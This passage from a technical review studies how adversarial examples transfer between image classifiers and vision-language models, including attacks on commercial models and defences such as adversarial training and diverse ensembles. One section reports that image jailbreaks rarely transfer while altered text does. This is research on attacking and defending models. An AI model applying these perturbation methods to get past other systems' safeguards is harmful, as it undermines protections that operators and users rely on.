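Liu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the best perturbation for $T$ surrogates approaches the best one for a population of models, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from that population. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition, since all the surrogates and targets were pretrained on ImageNet.

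### What the benchmark rates leave out

The two columns for four surrogates in the benchmark table show how much harder targeted transfer is than untargeted transfer. In a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen class has to score higher than every other class in a model the attacker can't see. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found that a standard targeted attack built on VGG16 transferred in 0.2% of cases on average, and that the paper's method raised this to 10.2%.

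Success rates can be much higher. The best targeted attack in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark succeeded 77.6% of the time on average across seven undefended networks other than the surrogate, but at most 2.9% of the time against four of the five defences they tested.

An attack's budget matters as much as its goal. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared PGD with six attacks designed to transfer, using an ordinary ResNet-50 to generate all the adversarial examples. They averaged results over three other ordinary networks and used only images that every network classified correctly before the attack.

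| Goal and budget | PGD | Best of the seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong answer, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen wrong answer, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen wrong answer, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that high untargeted rates at 16/255 may reflect damage to the image more than a shared weakness. PGD's results suggest that damage isn't the whole explanation, because its perturbations had the same maximum size but fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time. Attacks designed to transfer could still do more damage within the same budget. But a fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't prove that they do, because Demontis and colleagues' formula also predicts fewer successes with a smaller budget, even if the models' gradients are just as well aligned.

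The best targeted success rate in this comparison is also far below the best one in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, which tested a different set of attacks and allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks instead of 10. The claim that targeted attacks "rarely transfer" therefore depends partly on which attacks researchers have tried.

Even a high average transfer rate is a poor guide to whether an attack on any one image will transfer, as Katzir and Elovici's experiments showed, because gradient size and alignment differ from input to input.

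Most of these classifiers were also trained on ImageNet, so the attacker's surrogate in these benchmarks has much the same training data as the target. An attacker facing a private system may not have that advantage, and Richards and colleagues found that success could change with the overlap in training data. In the more realistic 2016 test on the commercial service Clarifai, only 18% of the targeted examples built on several ImageNet networks transferred, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

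### Models that read both images and text

Vision-language models take images and text as input, and many answer in text. They usually connect an image encoder, which turns a picture into internal features, to a language model. Attacks on the image transfer well between some of these models and hardly at all between others.

*Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (2024) found high transfer between ALBEF and TCL, two models with similar designs. Transfer was low between two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One version used a transformer as its image encoder, and the other used a convolutional network.

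A shared language model doesn't guarantee transfer either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built four question-answering systems that differed only in the image encoder. With a budget of 4/255, PGD succeeded on 35.0% of images against the system with an ordinary CLIP encoder. The same altered images fooled the other three, which had adversarially trained encoders, 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.0% of the time. Those three were also hard to fool directly, but white-box attacks on them still succeeded about 13% to 14% of the time.

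Attacks that change which object a model reports can transfer much more widely. Liu and colleagues built targeted examples on 12 CLIP encoders and showed them to commercial models of 2024. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the picture mentioned the chosen object. These are averages over five objects:

| Target | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
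| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

The rates at 8/255 are better evidence of a shared weakness than the higher rates at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues note that as the budget grows to 16/255 and beyond, the original picture matters less and the attack becomes more like drawing the chosen object. A model that mentions a faint cat in such a picture may be describing something that is really there. The rates at 8/255 are still far above most targeted rates for a single surrogate.

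*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images made to bypass a model's safeguards on more than 40 open models and found little or no transfer, even between models with the same image encoder or language model. Text altered for the same purpose did transfer among the 16 vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2025, especially within one family of language models.

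Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by treating an image as a perturbation of the language model's internal activity. These models all receive text in the same form, but each learns its own way of feeding image features into the language model. Gupta and colleagues give the same reason for why perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer between image classifiers. The exceptions in the 2024 study fit this explanation, because image attacks transferred partially between checkpoints of a single model and between models with the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different training data.

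## Whether robust training makes models fail more alike

Most targets in these attack studies had no defence. The usual defence is adversarial training, and studies appear to disagree about its effect on transfer. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found much less transfer between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones. Later studies found that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates and share more of their remaining weaknesses. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things and paired different networks.

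### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which one optimization sits inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the average is over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. In practice, each training step works like this:

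1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands, to get a perturbed version of each image.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as fixed.

Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbations fixed when computing the gradient for a weight update, even though the new weights may have a different worst perturbation. For smooth functions with a unique worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Real networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

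On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, robust training with a budget of 8/255 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The network was robust only relative to one trained normally, since it still failed on more than half of the attacked images.

Attacks could transfer either more or less between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones. If transfer comes from fragile patterns that many networks learn, adversarial training should reduce it, because a network gains little from learning a pattern that the attack keeps reversing. But this leaves robust networks with fewer useful patterns, so two of them may rely on more of the same ones. An attack strong enough to change those patterns would fool both networks.

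### Less transfer between robust copies

Mądry and colleagues trained a simple ResNet and one with layers ten times as wide, each with and without adversarial training. They then tested separately initialized targets on seven-step PGD examples from every surrogate. The table shows how many percentage points the target's accuracy fell below its accuracy on clean images when surrogate and target had the same width.

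| Surrogate and target | Simple networks | Wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 86.1 | 95.2 |
| Both robust | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The robust pairs lost about a quarter as much accuracy as the ordinary pairs. Mądry and colleagues concluded that training against a stronger attack reduces transfer.

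The same figures also show that robust networks share weaknesses. A robust target lost only 1.3 points to examples from an ordinary surrogate but 22 or 23 to examples from another robust network. Examples from robust surrogates did far less damage to ordinary targets than examples from ordinary surrogates did, so they weren't more effective in general. They evidently exploited weaknesses of robust networks that examples from ordinary networks with the same architecture did not.

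Mądry and colleagues also concluded that wider networks reduce transfer, because the wide robust target kept 64.2% accuracy under the transferred attack and the simple one kept 57.7%. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images. The attack lowered both networks' accuracy by almost the same number of points, so these two results don't show that width reduced transfer.

Their evidence about gradients is harder to interpret. On MNIST, the gradients of two adversarially trained networks were much less aligned than those of two ordinary ones. But the adversarial training used FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and they report elsewhere in the paper that training against FGSM with a large budget gives no robustness to PGD.

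They also looked inside two PGD-trained MNIST networks with different random starts and found the same unusual solution in both. Each network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer therefore did little more than copy the image and set faint pixels to zero, which removes small changes to dark areas. Training also biased the networks' outputs for each digit in very similar ways. This is only one pair, trained on very simple images, but it shows how robust training can lead separate networks to similar solutions.

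### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that a small amount of adversarial training can make a network a much better surrogate, even against ordinary targets. They used ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet with different $\ell_2$ budgets. The smaller training budget in the table, 0.1, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255 when spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

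They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, using 300 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the target model classified them as the chosen class.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained with budget 0.1 | Surrogate trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
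| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks, and attacks on them worked best when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1. The two transformers, ViT and CLIP, were easier to fool with a more robust surrogate. When the target was adversarially trained, examples from ordinary surrogates failed, and success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

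Springer and colleagues then tested whether the attack changed a target's internal features as well as its answer. They altered one image until it produced nearly the same response in the surrogate's last internal layer as a second image did. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target's internal responses to the two images. For ViT, the average similarity was 0.066 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.206 with a surrogate trained with a budget of 0.5, and 0.086 with a budget of 5. For most other targets, similarity was also highest at small or moderate training budgets.

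Based on these results, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in *Uncovering Universal Features* that slightly robust networks learn features that tend to overlap with those of every other network trained on the same dataset. They argued that the features of ordinary networks overlap much less with one another.

Both halves of this claim could be true if every network relies on some common features and some that are peculiar to it. An attack on an ordinary network would mostly exploit the peculiar features if they are the easiest to change. Experiments on CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues found a similar pattern, with most of a perturbation's squared length specific to the attacked network. Slight adversarial training may remove the most fragile peculiar features, so that the attack has to use the common ones. The network would then be a better surrogate without having learned anything that ordinary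 networks lack.

The claim about "every other network" is broader than the evidence supports, because all the ImageNet surrogates were ResNet50s. The experiments also don't separate the effect of sharing training images from the effect of sharing a distribution. CLIP is the most informative target because it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, and its results suggest that the common features don't depend on sharing one labelled dataset.

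### Why a little robustness works better than a lot

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the peak at small training budgets as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, which is the same quantity as gradient alignment. They call a network smooth if its loss gradient changes little as the input moves, and they measured this with the largest curvature of the loss around an image, called $\sigma$ below.

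Smoothness matters because a perturbation must move the input some distance from the original image. If the surrogate's gradient changes direction sharply over that distance, the attack follows changes that the target's gradient may not share.

Adversarial training makes a network smoother. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest increase that an attacker can cause. If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, that increase is approximately

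$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y) - L(f(x),y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2.$$

Training therefore penalizes curvature, and doubling the training budget quadruples the penalty. Assuming a zero gradient is convenient but unrealistic, yet the measurements agreed with the prediction. On both datasets, curvature fell quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to the gradients of ordinary targets kept falling as the budget grew. A small budget therefore gave most of the gain in smoothness with only a small loss of similarity.

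Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to a shift in the training data, since a network trained on perturbed images learns from a different distribution than a target trained on clean ones. To test this without adversarial training, they altered the data in other ways, such as blending pairs of images or softening the labels. These changes generally reduced similarity to ordinary targets too, though removing patches of an image had little or no effect.

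Across all the surrogates, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in the success of untargeted attacks, depending on the dataset, target and attack budget. For one CIFAR-10 target, raising the attack budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the correlation between success and gradient similarity from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the correlation between success and smoothness from 0.54 to 0.75. This would make sense if smoothness matters more the farther an attack moves from the image.

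The attack budget also affects how useful robust surrogates are. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an adversarially trained surrogate raised the success rate of targeted attacks on MobileNetV2 from 19.5% to 88.3% at 16/255, but only from 0.6% to 1.1% at 4/255. The large gains that Springer and colleagues reported also came from attacks at 16/255, so they may not carry over to smaller perturbations.

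A surrogate doesn't need adversarial training to get these benefits. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 surrogate with a penalty on how fast its outputs change as the pixels change, combined with sharpness-aware minimization, which Crawford and colleagues also tested. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, adversarial examples from this surrogate fooled a ResNet50 target 83.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for an adversarially trained surrogate and 54.3% for an ordinary one.

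### When the target learned from different data

An attacker may not know how the target's owner prepared the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore built adversarial examples on ResNet18 surrogates and tried them on VGG16 targets trained on altered versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives untargeted success rates for an ordinary surrogate and for one trained the same way as the target.

| How the target was trained | Ordinary surrogate | Matching surrogate |
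|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, budget 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% |
| Patches removed from images | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Patches swapped between images | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Pairs of images blended | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| Labels softened | 72.3% | 46.7% |

Training the surrogate the same way as the target helped a great deal when the target was adversarially trained, but it made the surrogate worse for three of the other four training methods.

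Similar gradients alone don't ensure that attacks transfer well. Training the surrogate on blended images raised its gradient similarity to the matching target from 0.038 to 0.160, yet transfer fell. On CIFAR-10, blending mostly made networks less smooth, which could explain why.

Adversarial training also made networks' gradients more similar when both networks had it. The average gradient similarity was 0.141 between two ordinary networks, 0.131 between an ordinary surrogate and a robust target, and 0.178 between two robust networks. Mądry and colleagues saw the opposite on MNIST, but their networks had trained against FGSM, and the training budget for the robust networks here was very small.

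In this experiment, "different data" means altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so the surrogate and target still shared their original examples. The results show the effect of altering those examples, but the experiment did not test a target trained on new ones.

### Thirty-six architectures

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, uses 36 architectures, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, again in both versions. The attack, MIG, adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. Its perturbation budget was 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs, so a lower number means more transfer.

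| | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |

*Defense That Attacks* presents the 13.2% as a paradox, in which a defence makes networks more vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples. But the robust networks had trained with a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's 16/255. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 already reduced their accuracy to between 3% and 13%, so they had little resistance left at 16/255.

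Comparing robust targets with ordinary ones is also unfair because robust networks are usually less accurate even without an attack. The robust versions in this collection classified between 50% and 72% of clean images correctly, and the transfer test included images that the target would have misclassified anyway.

Comparing two surrogates on the same targets avoids both problems. Switching from an ordinary surrogate to a robust one lowered the accuracy of robust targets by a further 35 points, but that of ordinary targets by only 6. Robust networks therefore share weaknesses that attacks built on ordinary networks mostly miss, as in the 2017 results, and here the pattern held across different architectures. The comparison doesn't show whether two robust networks have more in common than two ordinary ones.

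There were exceptions among the ordinary networks. Examples transferred well between close relatives, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, even without adversarial training.

### Where robust networks are sensitive

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for a sign of shared weakness that doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. They compared four ordinary and four robust ImageNet classifiers, using two convolutional architectures (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B).

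Their sensitivity map reduces the gradient $G$ at each colour value to one of three labels:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } G > \tau,\\ -1 & \text{if } G < -\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ was $10^{-5}$. A label of +1 means raising the value noticeably raises the loss, −1 means lowering the value noticeably raises the loss, and 0 means small changes barely affect it. The similarity of two networks is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, 0) and (+1, 0, −1, +1) have a cosine of $2/\sqrt{2\times 3}$, or about 0.82.

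Wang and colleagues preferred these maps to full gradients because robust networks have near-zero gradients at many pixels. Comparing full gradients counts those pixels, although an attacker gains little by changing them.

Cosine similarity was consistently positive between robust classifiers, even when their architectures differed, and near zero if either classifier was ordinary. The many zeros in the robust maps can't explain the positive similarity by themselves. If the remaining signs were random, agreements and disagreements would cancel, and the average cosine would be about zero.

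They then attacked the classifiers with PGD at 4/255. The transfer rate, normalised by the success rate of a direct attack on the target, followed the same pattern as the maps. Sharing an architecture didn't help attacks transfer when only one network was robust. Examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 in 0.4% of cases, although a direct attack succeeded in 32.2%.

The three robust image encoders in their question-answering systems also shared weaknesses. Adversarial examples transferred between them in 6% to 12% of cases. After normalisation, the rate was 43% to 91%, far higher than among the robust classifiers. But these encoders are all robust versions of the same CLIP model, so they don't count as independently trained. Wang and colleagues also report strong transfer between purification defences, which try to clean an image before classifying it.

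The claim in their title that one breach "exposes the family" is too strong for the robust classifiers. PGD examples transferred between them in only 5.8% of cases on average at a perturbation size of 4/255, or about 18% after normalisation. At 16/255 the average rate was 37.2%, but some of the errors at that size may come from damage to the image.

### Raw rates and relative rates

A raw transfer rate measures how often an attack made on one network (the surrogate) fools another (the target). A relative rate, such as the normalised transfer rate, measures how much of the target's own weakness those attacks can expose.

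The table applies both measures to the two studies for which both can be calculated. For Mądry and colleagues, it uses the accuracy lost to transferred and direct attacks. For Wang and colleagues, it uses examples built on ResNet-50 and averages the results over the other three architectures. The attacks include OPS, which is designed to transfer and computes gradients on transformed versions of the image. The relative rates for these ordinary targets are based on the assumption that direct attacks succeed almost every time, as PGD did on the ordinary ResNet-50.

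| Experiment | Raw, ordinary pairs | Raw, robust pairs | Relative, ordinary pairs | Relative, robust pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, simple networks, 8/255 | 86.1 points | 21.7 points | 94% | 67% |
| Mądry, wide networks, 8/255 | 95.2 points | 23.1 points | 105% | 62% |
| Wang, PGD, 4/255 | 2.8% | 4.5% | about 3% | 14% |
| Wang, OPS, 4/255 | 14.3% | 4.3% | about 14% | 12% |

In the 2017 experiment, the relative measure greatly narrows the gap, but ordinary pairs still have more in common, so the choice of measure explains only part of the conflict.

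The results also differ partly because the studies compared different kinds of network pairs. Mądry and colleagues compared retrained copies of the same architecture. Between ordinarily trained copies, transferred examples already worked about as well as direct attacks, so adversarial training could hardly have increased transfer. Wang and colleagues compared different architectures, between which ordinary PGD examples rarely transfer, so there was far more room for an increase.

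The difference between robust and ordinary pairs also depends on the attack. With PGD, the relative rate is 14% for robust pairs and 3% for ordinary pairs, but with OPS the ordinary pairs also reach about 14%. Ordinary networks with different architectures evidently do share weaknesses, but PGD tends to miss them, probably because it follows directions that work only on the surrogate. The near-zero similarity between their sensitivity maps shows that their gradients differ at the clean image, but doesn't rule out shared weaknesses that a better attack would find. Between robust networks, OPS did no better than PGD, which suggests that adversarial training had already removed many of the directions that work only on the surrogate.

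These last comparisons use one surrogate and three targets, and the robust networks came from several training methods, so a difference of a few points means little. A better test would train several copies of each architecture with and without adversarial training, then use the same attacks on every pair. So far, the evidence suggests only that adversarial training usually leaves fewer weaknesses for a transferred attack to exploit, and that those that remain are easier to find with another robust network than with an ordinary one. Whether two robust networks share a larger proportion of their weaknesses than two ordinary networks do depends on the architectures and the attack.

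## Training models to fail differently

Adversarial training removes some of a network's weaknesses but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers can instead leave each network with some weaknesses and try to make those weaknesses differ between networks. They then combine the networks into an ensemble, which classifies an input by averaging its members' probabilities. If an attack fools one member, the others can still give the correct class the highest average probability.

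### Why an ordinary ensemble gives little protection

Suppose an attacker knows all $M$ members of an ensemble and wants to raise their average loss. If each member's gradient has length 1 and any two have an alignment of $q$, the average gradient has length

$$\sqrt{q + \frac{1-q}{M}}.$$

A small perturbation with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ raises an ensemble's average loss by about $\epsilon$ times the length of its members' average loss gradient. Suppose the members' gradients are equally long and each pair has cosine similarity $q$. If $q = 1$, the ensemble is as vulnerable as a single network. If $q = 0.5$, adding members reduces the attack's effect by at most 29%. If the gradients are perpendicular ($q = 0$), the attacker needs 1.7 times the budget to raise the average loss of three members as much as that of a single network, and 2.8 times the budget for eight.

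Ordinary training provides very little of this protection. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ensembles of three, five and eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked each ensemble with PGD. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, less than 3/255, the attacks cut accuracy from about 94% to 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.8%, respectively.

Two methods from 2019, ADP and GAL, tried to make an ensemble's members differ more. According to *Two is Better than One* (2025), ADP rewards members for distributing probability differently across the wrong classes. GAL penalizes cosine similarity between their gradients. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 60% to 70% of adversarial examples still transferred between members trained with ADP. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

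### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE works with the fragile patterns that members have learned instead of their outputs or gradients. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and an unrelated image $x_s$ with label $y_s$.
2. Change $x_s$, within a budget, until layer $l$ of member $j$ responds to it almost as it does to $x$:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

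3. Train every other member $i$ to give $x'_j$ the label $y_s$.
4. Do the same with each member in the role of $j$.

A person would still see $x_s$ in the changed image, but member $j$ tends to classify it as $y$. Ilyas and colleagues labeled such images $y$ so that a new network would learn the fragile patterns. Training member $i$ on them with the label $y_s$ instead teaches it to ignore the patterns that misled member $j$.

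The loss for member $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_i(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} L(f_i(x'_j), y_s)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the member accurate on ordinary images. The second is small when the images that mislead other members don't mislead this one, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Yang and colleagues had considered rewarding member $i$ for a high loss on the label $y$, but that reward has no upper limit and could make training diverge. In the final version they dropped the first term, because $x'_j$ is so close to $x_s$ that the second term also trains the member to classify ordinary images.

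This resembles adversarial training, except that a member never trains on attacks against itself, so it can keep using a fragile pattern as long as the other members don't rely on that pattern. The members no longer train independently, since each learns from the others' responses.

In a three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of adversarial examples transferred between members at an attack budget of 0.03. The table shows how the whole ensemble performed.

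| Three-member ensemble | Clean accuracy | Transferred attacks, 0.03 | Direct attack, 0.01 | Direct attack, 0.03 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1 hour |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 2 hours |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 7.5 hours |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | 11.5 hours |

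To test DVERGE against transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues built 30 adversarial versions of each image on ordinary ensembles and counted an image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE met this standard on about half of the images and lost less than 3 percentage points of clean accuracy, but it offered almost no protection against a direct attack with the same perturbation budget. With eight models in the ensemble, accuracy rose to 65.0% under transferred attacks and 10.7% under the direct attack.

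Members of larger ensembles are harder to keep from sharing weaknesses. In a five-member ensemble trained with a budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples built on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those built on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues had no explanation for this. The computation needed for training also grows quickly, because each member trains on images from every other member, which gives 6 combinations for three members and 56 for eight.

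### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

GAL's failure raises the question of why reducing gradient similarity doesn't stop transfer. *TRS* (2021) addresses it with two theorems. The more useful one gives an upper limit on how often a targeted attack can fool both of two models, $F$ and $G$:

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

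Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean image. $B$ is the largest size of either model's gradient, and $S$ is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input. $\beta$ limits how fast each gradient can change as the input moves, so a small $\beta$ means a smooth model. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

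If two gradients have a cosine of $S$, no direction has a cosine above $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ with both. At least one model's loss on the attacker's chosen label therefore falls by at most $\epsilon B\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$, plus an allowance for curvature. That model's loss on the correct label rises by at most $\epsilon B$, plus a similar allowance. The attack can then succeed only if that model already had a high loss on the clean image, and an accurate model has a high loss on few clean images.

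Reducing $S$ alone does little to lower the limit. For example, if $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.1$, $\ell_{\min} = 3$, $\epsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.2$, the limit is 12.5% when the gradients have identical directions and about 9% when they are perpendicular. Halving the size of the gradients while keeping their directions identical lowers it from 12.5% to 5.6%. With the original gradient size but $\beta\epsilon^2 = 1.3$, the denominator is negative even for perpendicular gradients, so the theorem gives no limit.

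The other theorem gives a lower bound of the form $C - k\sqrt{1-S'}$, where $S'$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients. It is meant to guarantee transfer when the gradients are similar. As published, it guarantees nothing even for two identical models, although every adversarial example transfers between them. In that case $S' = 1$ and the bound reduces to $C$, which can't be positive if $k$ is positive.

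A small example makes the role of smoothness clearer. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be three input values, and suppose two models have the losses

$$u + 0.01\sin(1000v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u + 0.01\sin(1000w).$$

At the origin, their gradients are $(1, 10, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$, with a cosine of only about 0.01. But the sine terms never add more than 0.01, while raising $u$ by 0.5 raises both losses by 0.5. The sine terms make the gradients differ, even though the two models have the same weakness over larger distances.

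The training method in *TRS* therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x L_F, \nabla_x L_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_F\| + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_G\|\Big).$$

The first term pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. Without the absolute value, training would push them in opposite directions, and the members would contradict each other. The second term shrinks the gradients at the point near $x$ where they are largest, which also tends to make the models smoother.

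| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under FGSM, 0.02 | Under PGD, 0.01 | Under PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First penalty, plus small gradients at $x$ itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Both penalties | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

With the first penalty alone, the ensemble looked robust to the single-step FGSM but failed completely against PGD. One would expect this if training had added ripples and left the broader weakness in place.

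In the later paper *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited how much each layer of three ResNet-18s could amplify a change in its input. Each network became more robust, but a larger share of its adversarial examples fooled the others. This seems to contradict the advice to make members smoother, but the two results are compatible because the papers use different measures. The theorem in *TRS* bounds the share of all images on which both models fail, whereas *LOTOS* reports the strict transfer rate, which is the share of successful attacks on one model that also fool another. If an attack fools one model on 80 images out of 100 and a second on 40 of those, the strict transfer rate is 50%. If smoothing reduces these numbers to 30 and 24, the rate rises to 80% although fewer images fool both.

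LOTOS adds a penalty during training when the same layer in two ensemble members responds strongly to the same input directions. It raised accuracy under transferred attacks by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by up to 10.7 points when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues added it to earlier methods.

### Combining diversity with adversarial training

Because diverse members are still weak individually, later methods mostly combine diversity with adversarial training. Yang and colleagues had already tried this in 2020. With eight members, adding diversity to adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 85.0% but lowered accuracy under a direct attack at 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%.

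Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, proposed iGAT, which can be added to an existing ensemble. It builds adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and gives each one to a single member for training. The members that assign the highest probability to the correct class are the likeliest to receive it. If $r$ is a member's rank among $N$, its chance is

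$$p = \frac{2^{N-r}}{2^N - 1},$$

so with eight members the best one gets the example about half the time. Another penalty applies when the ensemble is wrong, and targets the member most confident in a wrong class.

Deng and Mu tested ensembles of eight small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding iGAT to ADP raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 40.4%, and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 85.0%. Adding it to DVERGE raised accuracy under attack only from 39.2% to 39.5%. The "up to 17%" improvement in their abstract is relative and corresponds to 6.6 percentage points for ADP under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.6%.

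Their figures for DVERGE almost certainly refer to a version with adversarial training, because they are close to Yang and colleagues' results for that combination, and DVERGE alone kept only 10.7% under a weaker attack. Adversarial training therefore probably accounts for much of the robustness in this comparison. *TRS*, by contrast, kept only 9.1% under AutoAttack.

Deng and Mu also proved that two networks can do better on average than one, but the proof covers only fully connected networks and pairs of similar images from different classes. In their experiments, the ensemble did best when each member specialized in examples it already handled fairly well. This rule produced 46.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.6% for random assignment and 41.3% for giving each example to the members that handled it worst.

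A successor, CEAT, relies more on cooperation than on diversity. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three small ResNets on attacks against the whole ensemble. When training each member, they gave extra weight to images on which the other two disagreed, because its vote decides those. On CIFAR-10, CEAT reached 85.7% accuracy on clean images and 51.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.3% for DVERGE under the same attack in the same study. Using four members, or three of different depths, raised accuracy under AutoAttack only to about 53%, and the fourth member added considerably to training time.

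Most of CEAT's advantage over DVERGE came from its basic training procedure. Without the extra weighting and related penalties, the ensemble had 56.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 59.3% for the full method and 48.7% for DVERGE.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

An attacker who can see the whole ensemble can search for one perturbation that fools its averaged output, without needing an example that transfers from one member to the rest. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that standard attacks, including AutoAttack, did this badly and made ensembles look much more robust than they were.

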